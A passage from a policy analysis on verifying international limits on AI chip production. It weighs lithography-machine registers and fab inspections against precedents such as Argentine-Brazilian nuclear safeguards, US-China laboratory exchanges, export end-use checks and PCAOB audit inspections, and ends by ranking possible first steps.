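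The 75 per cent is also plausible. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gave it as the average availability of EUV machines in 2019, or about 85 per cent for customers who put off updates. Available machines are not always busy, however. ASML slides published by EUV Litho (2023) show that the best machine averaged just over 2,900 wafers a day in its best week of 2022, about 75 per cent of its rated speed. Only 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers that year, and half a million is about 36 per cent of what a machine rated at 160 wafers an hour could expose without stopping.

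| Assumptions | One machine, wafers a month | Three machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 an hour, 75 per cent, 20 exposures | 5,400 | 16,200 |
| 220 an hour, 75 per cent, 20 exposures | 5,900 | 17,800 |
| 220 an hour, 85 per cent, 20 exposures | 6,700 | 20,200 |
| 160 an hour, 75 per cent, 20 exposures | 4,300 | 13,000 |
| Best week of 2022, 20 exposures | 4,400 | 13,100 |
| Half a million exposures a year, 20 per wafer | 2,100 | 6,300 |
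| 220 an hour, 75 per cent, 10 exposures | 11,900 | 35,600 |
| Immersion DUV, 275 an hour, 75 per cent, 80 exposures | 1,900 | 5,600 |

The number of exposures makes the biggest difference. Chipmakers rarely publish it and it varies from one process to another, so the figure of 20 is an assumption. The last row uses the American Enterprise Institute's figures of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for an immersion machine and more than 80 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip. This row probably understates what a missing immersion machine could do, because fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper machines, although the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each.

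Upgrades are a bigger gap in the register than a few lost machines. The NXE:3800E first handled 195 wafers an hour, and an upgrade to 220 was promised for later, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. If all 112 machines in the example received that upgrade, the country would gain the capacity of 14 more machines, and an inspector who only counted machines would miss it. Such upgrades are common. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose by 26 per cent in 2025, partly because customers upgraded more EUV machines. The register should therefore record each machine's speed as well as its serial number.

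### Inspections by right

Published proposals rate fab inspections as more feasible than most other ways of checking an AI agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims, builds any agreed controls into its chips, and makes or ships nothing without authorization. They rate the feasibility as high and think governments could start in less than a year. They count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips. They rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and components, including EUV machines, as medium and one to three years away, partly because many of the raw materials also go into other products.

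These ratings assume that governments badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart imagine worldwide political will like that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The staffing, at least, looks manageable. If each of 20 fabs had 30 resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did, the total would be 600. ABACC covers 75 sites with about 100 part-time inspectors, but they do not have to watch a production line day and night.

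The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than inspections. Monitors would follow every new AI chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. A fab where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council, initially made up of the United States and China, could cap yearly production. The United States and China would also both have to approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between or within member countries. If the Netherlands joined, ASML would need China's consent to deliver a machine to Arizona. A government might accept these terms to prevent human extinction, but it would be very unlikely to accept them as a confidence-building measure.

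Harack and colleagues at Oxford are the most doubtful. They expect inspectors in a data centre to learn little beyond what they came to check, but think that mutual checking of advanced chip production "may not be politically feasible". Firms such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, depend on trade secrets that a foreign inspector might pick up, and their governments would treat a leak as a security risk. However, Harack and colleagues want to be sure that a chip contains no hidden backdoor, which means following its design and manufacture closely. Inspectors who only count machines and wafers have an easier task and do not need to know how the chips are made.

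Work from 2026 mostly compares existing ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten found that three of eight detailed proposals included fab inspections and six included tracking chip production. They considered only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls inspections of data centres, fabs and chip stores "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The readiness rating it cites is for data centres, so its claim about fabs is partly a guess.

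The countries must also decide who sends the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 33 arms control treaties and found that in bilateral ones the two countries inspected each other directly 95 per cent of the time. ABACC, a joint agency for two countries, is therefore unusual. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did, and those inspectors relied far more on cameras and other remote monitoring. For a worldwide AI treaty, the three recommend a new organization that would monitor continuously. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. For two countries starting with a handful of fabs, direct inspections have more precedent, and a joint agency could follow if the arrangement lasted.

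### Where the comparison fails

Argentina and Brazil owned the nuclear plants they opened, but private companies own most of the leading fabs and make chips for competing customers who insist on secrecy. A president could not invite a rival into such a fab the way Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. The government would need the owner's consent or a new law, and the owner would reasonably ask who would pay if a manufacturing recipe leaked.

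A register of chipmaking machines could be checked against the records of a supplier in a third country. The SCCC had no such check, because Argentina and Brazil built their own enrichment equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, about 90 per cent of the immersion DUV machines, which it often services at the customer's site, roughly every six months. But the Netherlands would have to let ASML share its records, and it is hardly neutral. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* recounts that the Netherlands blocked EUV sales to China at the Trump administration's urging.

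Export controls and verification also conflict here. The American Enterprise Institute wants the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing advanced DUV machines in China. That might gradually wear down China's fleet, but it would end regular visits by the outsiders who best know where the machines are and what condition they are in. Chinese companies are also developing their own machines, which will not appear in ASML's records.

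TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, mainly in Taiwan, and two of the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory they need are South Korean. Reciprocal visits between American and Chinese fabs would therefore miss most of the world's production of these chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement might work for international inspectors at fabs, but the nuclear one is no precedent for admitting Chinese inspectors.

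The hardest difference to overcome is that the same machine can make lawful and unlawful chips on the same day, such as phone chips in the morning and AI chips in the afternoon. An inspector can sample uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it. A lithography machine provides nothing comparable to sample, although its logs would help if the owner handed them over unaltered. The chips themselves are easier to tell apart. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working out a chip's performance from its design or by taking finished samples apart. But taking a chip apart destroys it, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so testing a sample cannot establish what the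 rest of the batch contains.

Inspectors may therefore do better to count AI chips at the packaging plant, where workers attach the memory, and use the fab register to check the total. If the machines could have printed 50,000 wafers but the packaging plants received dies from only 30,000, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 20,000, most of which would have been made into chips for phones and laptops.

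Even a complete count of new production would leave out the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. They think investigators could trace most of them to an owner, but about a million would remain unaccounted for.

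## Whether the United States and China could begin

The United States and China have already given each other access to places and records they guard closely. American weapons scientists have walked through China's nuclear test tunnels, and US regulators have read the audit files of Chinese state-owned companies. How these arrangements began, and what ended or saved them, is better evidence about chip-factory visits than either government's statements about AI.

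### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

Much of what outsiders know about the nuclear contacts comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. The contacts started with Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose ties to China's weapons programme were not public. Yang toured Los Alamos in 1978 and later invited Harold Agnew, who had just stepped down as its director, to China. Agnew agreed to a second trip only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. In 1982 he walked through the tunnels and took some rock cores home for Los Alamos to analyse.

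As with the rock in Kazakhstan, the cores could help analysts work out an explosion's size from its seismic waves. According to an article from the American Foreign Service Association, what American visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. Chinese scientists evidently came to see the risk. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) reports that in 1996 the institute that had run China's tests declined a joint study of seismic waves from mining because the data might reveal past yields.

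The two countries did not give each other equal access. Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. When Chinese weapons officials toured the American laboratories in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the US Department of Energy refused. That October, Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons institute, at Mianyang in Sichuan. He learned only later that the institute had exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week to test ideas for a more advanced generation of warheads.

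The State Department approved a formal exchange programme in July 1994 but limited the initial work to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The scientists met unofficially, but officials from six US agencies and White House offices oversaw the American side. Each country paid its own expenses. The main result was a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 of how to guard and account for nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm computer and accounting software.

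A congressional committee under Christopher Cox then ended the programme. The committee first investigated American satellite companies that used Chinese rockets, then turned to the laboratories. On 25 May 1999 it reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The report listed contacts with laboratory scientists among China's methods. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that elaborate controls had covered the exchanges from the start. He worked at Livermore, one of the participating laboratories, and Hecker had helped to create the programme, so both had reason to defend it. But a separate intelligence panel, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, partly supports them. It found that China had engaged in espionage, but judged that China had probably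 used the information to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel still saw potential value in laboratory contacts.

US agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke it off. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons institute, told Hecker that China was willing to resume but needed a letter from a senior American official. The general in charge wanted the letter to say that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and never sent the letter.

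The wording mattered to China because the Cox Report had humiliated the people who had let American visitors in. Many Chinese readers believed its claim that their country's bomb designers had relied on stolen American work, as did some of the designers' friends and relatives. The government held a gala and gave the designers medals to repair the damage. China's civilian nuclear institutes later resumed work with the American laboratories, including Los Alamos. The laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint project produced a nuclear security training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016.

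### Export-control checks

The US government licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it rarely sends officers to check that the buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), an audit for Congress, counted 26,340 licences in the fiscal years 2000 to 2002, more than a quarter of them for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. The Commerce Department had checked few of them.

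In April 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures for visits to Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, wrote that the understanding had resolved "a long-standing issue". China hoped for easier access to American technology. That October the head of BIS, Kenneth Juster, said his teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions.

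Access still depended on China's commerce ministry. In 2007 BIS began letting a few approved Chinese companies import some controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. An American research group alleged that two of the first five had military ties, and the scheme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* reports that the ministry agreed to American site visits early in 2009.

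By October 2022 China had allowed no checks for more than two years. The pandemic may explain part of the gap. BIS then announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it could move the company from its Unverified List, which makes trade harder, to its Entity List, which can cut the company off from American technology almost completely. Over the following year BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Cooperation also helped 27 Chinese companies get off the Unverified List in August 2023.

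Officials were cautious about the change. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said in December 2022 that it was "not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). In August 2023 the two governments set up a group to exchange information on enforcing export controls. At its first meeting, the Americans explained how they expected checks to work (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The group is the closest the two countries have come to the Argentine-Brazilian working group on this subject, though its members met to discuss American rules, not a joint system.

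### Audit inspections since 2022

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For years China denied it access to Chinese auditors' files. Joint supervision was expected to restart in early 2012, according to a December 2011 article linked in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

The United States and China took more than a decade to agree on audit inspections, and an American law sped up the process. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 requires the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to determine whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting auditors fully. If so, US regulators must eventually stop trading in the companies that use those auditors. Hundreds of Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges. In August 2022 China's securities regulator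 and finance ministry agreed to give the PCAOB complete access to files and staff at any firm it chose. Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, describing this access as "with no loopholes and no exceptions".

The PCAOB tested the promise at once. It picked KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm without consulting the Chinese government, according to TMTPost, and its inspectors saw unredacted papers and questioned the auditors directly. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* reports that 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong on the audits of eight companies that were state-owned or in sensitive industries. That December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes it as saying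 that this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created".

The inspections led the PCAOB to fine three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. American suspicion remains. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether access was really robust, according to Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. That October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit by a head of the agency. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing.

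The audit inspections are the best precedent for inspections by right. Americans choose the firm, see the complete files and can punish violations they find, and the arrangement has lasted through four years of bad relations. But it is one-way. Chinese companies accept it because they want American investors' money, and Beijing has no similar leverage over American companies' auditors. The export checks are also one-way, and China admitted officers when refusing began to carry serious consequences. The weapons laboratories' exchange was meant to be reciprocal, but there was no penalty for leaving, and a political scandal ended it.

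Threats of this kind would work less well for chip factories. Washington has already put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List and kept EUV machines out of China, so it has less left to threaten, though it could still offer to ease these restrictions.

### Chips and AI talks in late 2026

Export controls on chipmaking machines have tightened in stages. The Netherlands extended its licensing to more DUV machines and to measuring equipment in September 2024, after Chinese chipmakers had spent about two years stocking up. Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales that year, according to the American Enterprise Institute. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that adapts such machines to print a layer in several exposures. The MATCH Act, a bill from 15 members of Congress from both parties, would go further and ban the sale and servicing of the most important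 machines.

China's production is growing from a low base. The American Enterprise Institute puts it at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most of their dies came from a stockpile that TSMC had made before sanctions stopped it. SMIC therefore has to replace those dies as well as expand. It has been testing a Chinese-made DUV machine for 7-nanometre chips, according to a news report that the institute cites. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

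The two governments have said little to each other about AI that would lead to inspections. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As in the 1985 declaration, neither side gave anything up, but Biden and Xi did not set up a working group. Three months later the new vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to develop rules and share technology.

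China is more guarded when a proposal would limit it. It refuses to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. Hecker puts it at about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 5,200 for the United States, and quotes the official Chinese line, "one should not ask the restrained to do more". Chinese officials could make the same argument about chips as long as China makes only a few per cent of the world's best ones.

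### The conditions of 1985–1991 compared

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil | United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear | Low, with no war since 1828 | High, with a possible war over Taiwan |
| Parity | Both could enrich uranium by 1987 | China is far behind in advanced chips |
| Shared grievances | Both resented American nuclear controls | One side imposes the controls on the other |
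| Outside pressure | Washington wanted both to accept safeguards | No outside power can press both |
| Budgets | Shrinking | Growing very fast |
| Control over the sector | State-owned plants, but Brazil's armed forces resisted | Private fabs in the United States, much stronger state control in China |
| Contacts among technicians | Regular visits since the 1970s | Few between weapons scientists, more through the chip trade |

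Nearly every row is worse for the United States and China, but the rows are not equally important. High fear makes the first step harder, but it also makes a successful inspection more useful, because the inspector's government does not already believe what the inspection will show. Once both leaders wanted a treaty, the Americans and Soviets carried out their joint nuclear tests in 1988 even though they still greatly feared each other.

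The lack of parity is a bigger obstacle. Brazil put off visits while it was behind and opened Aramar after announcing its own success. A Chinese government that followed the same logic would resist any limit that froze its present share, and would agree to visits at most. American officials would worry that visits would help China catch up.

The United States and China lack the outside pressure that Argentina and Brazil felt, and it is hard to replace. In 1990 Menem and Collor wanted better relations with a stronger country, and accepting inspections was a way to get them. The Netherlands and Taiwan matter greatly to the chip industry, but neither could make Washington and Beijing accept inspectors. A serious accident with an AI system might have a similar effect by frightening both governments at once. The accident protocol that Argentina and Brazil signed after Chernobyl is a precedent,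 but it was one of their least demanding agreements.

Argentina and Brazil could save money by giving up parts of their programmes. The United States and China also lack this incentive because budgets are growing, and chip companies would lose sales by closing a production line for inspectors. The inspections themselves would cost very little by the industry's standards.

Beijing could arrange factory visits more easily than Washington because it has more control over its chip sector. When China's commerce ministry decided in late 2022 to allow export checks, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 130 of them in about a year. An American president would have to persuade a company's lawyers and probably its customers before opening a fab. But Beijing's control also gives Americans a reason for distrust, since the ministry could tell a fab's managers what to hide.

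Contacts between American and Chinese technicians are weaker than those between Argentine and Brazilian technicians were, but they offer some hope. After 2013 China restricted foreign travel for its nuclear specialists, so Hecker and his Stanford colleagues mostly met them in Beijing, where they held workshops from 2014 to 2022. In 1994 Yang Fujia had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The weapons institute's director could approve a scientist's visit himself, but an official's visit had to go through the government. If the same is true of Chinese chip research institutes, engineers may be able to start before diplomats do.

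### The cost of letting the visitor see how controls fail

A visit to an advanced Chinese fab would create a problem that Argentina and Brazil did not have. The visitors might see how SMIC gets around American controls, such as which older machines it has adapted, which parts come from abroad and which Chinese equipment works. Washington could then ban those parts. The Chinese host could keep every promise about AI chips and still lose its suppliers because it allowed the visit.

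Brazil had worried about foreign suppliers in 1985, but it did not depend on Argentina for supplies. When Alfonsín visited Aramar, he could not cut off anything the centrifuges needed. An American visitor to a Chinese fab, by contrast, would represent the government that writes the export controls.

The risk also makes a refusal hard to interpret. In the earlier Pilcaniyeu example, the probability that a host would open its plant is 0.8 if it is honest and 0.3 if it is a deceiver. The visitor is initially 70 per cent confident that the host is honest. If the fear of new export controls halved both probabilities, they would fall to 0.4 and 0.15.

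| | Chance of an invitation | Belief after a visit | Belief after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the fear of new controls | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| With it | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

A visit would be just as reassuring as before, but half as likely. A refusal would lower confidence only from 0.70 to 0.62, because an honest fab would have a good reason to stay closed. Sarney would have looked suspicious if he had kept Aramar shut, but Xi could refuse and, with some justification, blame the export controls.

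The United States could promise not to design new controls using anything its visitors learned. ABACC's inspectors have a similar duty of secrecy, but they do not work for a government that is trying to slow the other country down. American officials would still remember which machine had surprised them, and Congress could ignore the president's promise. It would be safer for the host if the visitors came from a third country and reported only an agreed count of machines.

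A trade might work better than a promise. The Netherlands could let ASML service advanced DUV machines in China only if they were on a register and inspectors could count them, rather than ending the servicing, as the American Enterprise Institute wants. Chinese fabs would then keep their servicing by letting inspectors count their machines, much as Chinese companies kept their American investors by opening their audit files. The drawback is that this would keep machines working that Washington would like to see wear out.

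Otherwise China may wait until its own lithography machines work well. A visitor's report could then do less damage, and the government might even enjoy showing the machines off, as Brazil did with Aramar. By then American controls would have lost much of their effect.

### Sceptics and advocates

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published the sceptics' case in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an agreement would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They say China is behind and would therefore gain if everyone else slowed down while it kept working. They also cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World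 War, which other countries noticed but did nothing about.

The warning about enforcement is sound. The Guadalajara treaty's weak penalties were enough for two countries with little to fear from each other, but they would not be enough for the United States and China. In the audit inspections, China let a foreign regulator fine its accounting firms, so it does not always block enforcement. But it gave way under a threat to its companies' money, which is how Dodge and Hochberg think pressure should work.

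Their argument about verification is weaker. The paper notes that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part that contains it. They say that inspectors can't count AI capability, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is true of software, but in the same pages they urge the United States to exploit its hold over lithography machines, advanced packaging and other scarce inputs. If a government can deny a rival something because few companies make it and it is hard to replace, inspectors can probably count it too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

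That paper also proposes an incentive similar to the one behind the audit inspections. Countries could import the best AI chips only if they accepted international oversight of their AI companies. This would give China a reason to join, but that reason would probably weaken as Chinese fabs improved. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

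Advocates want the technical work to start before governments agree on limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The laboratory exchange programme supports the case for starting early, since it took four years to get from official approval to its first demonstration even though it used existing nuclear accounting methods. If leaders wanted a chip agreement after a crisis and nobody had tested a way to count lithography machines, they would have to rely on promises or wait.

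But technical contacts do not lead to agreements by themselves. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of Livermore, which found that unofficial nuclear talks between the two countries had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and doctrines but had not changed policy or reduced mistrust much. Hecker thinks the laboratory exchanges could have gone further if politicians had left them alone, which is possible but cannot be tested.

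### Possible first steps, from cheapest to most expensive

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each step would cost the host, starting with the cheapest.

| Step | Cost to the host | What the rival learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agree not to hide declared fabs from satellites | Almost none | New buildings, power lines and expansions |
| 2. Hold regular meetings of export and chip officials | Staff time and some political criticism | How the other side makes and enforces its rules |
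| 3. Test counting methods together on a research line | Some equipment and travel | Whether the methods work, but nothing about real production |
| 4. Exchange confidential lists of fabs | Possible targets for sanctions or attack | Which sites the other side admits to |
| 5. Tour one older fab in each country | Some trade secrets | Machines and floor space at one site |
| 6. Count registered machines at all declared fabs | Evidence of how controls fail | An upper limit on declared production |
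| 7. Tour one advanced fab in each country | The most valuable secrets and the risk of new controls | The real state of the technology at one site |

The first step, a pledge not to interfere with satellite monitoring or hide fabs from it, has a long history between rivals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in arms control treaties that forbid interference with satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Satellites already photograph fabs, so neither country would give up much, but suddenly putting a roof over a construction site would then count as a breach. The photographs could not show which machines were inside.

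Joint tests on a research line seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. They would resemble the 1998 demonstration near Beijing, in which both countries supplied equipment and neither opened a weapons plant. Engineers could tag and seal a few old lithography machines, monitor them with cameras, and let one team try to fool the other. Both governments would learn how many inspectors a real agreement needed. The tests would not reassure anyone about existing fabs, so they would do little to reduce fear in the short run.

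Tours of older fabs are possible if relations improve somewhat. The hosts could remove most of the danger of new controls by picking sites where every imported machine already has a licence. The guests would learn little that they could not learn from ASML's records. The visits would mainly serve to make each government work out who has to approve a foreign engineer's visit.

Tours of advanced fabs are unlikely in the next few years and would be a poor place to start. Brazil opened Aramar when its success was public and its guest could not harm it. Neither condition now holds for SMIC's advanced lines, and an American company would gain nothing from showing its best process to a Chinese competitor. Counting chipmaking machines is more promising, even though it covers more sites, because the counters would not need to see a process running and the Netherlands could offer maintenance in return.
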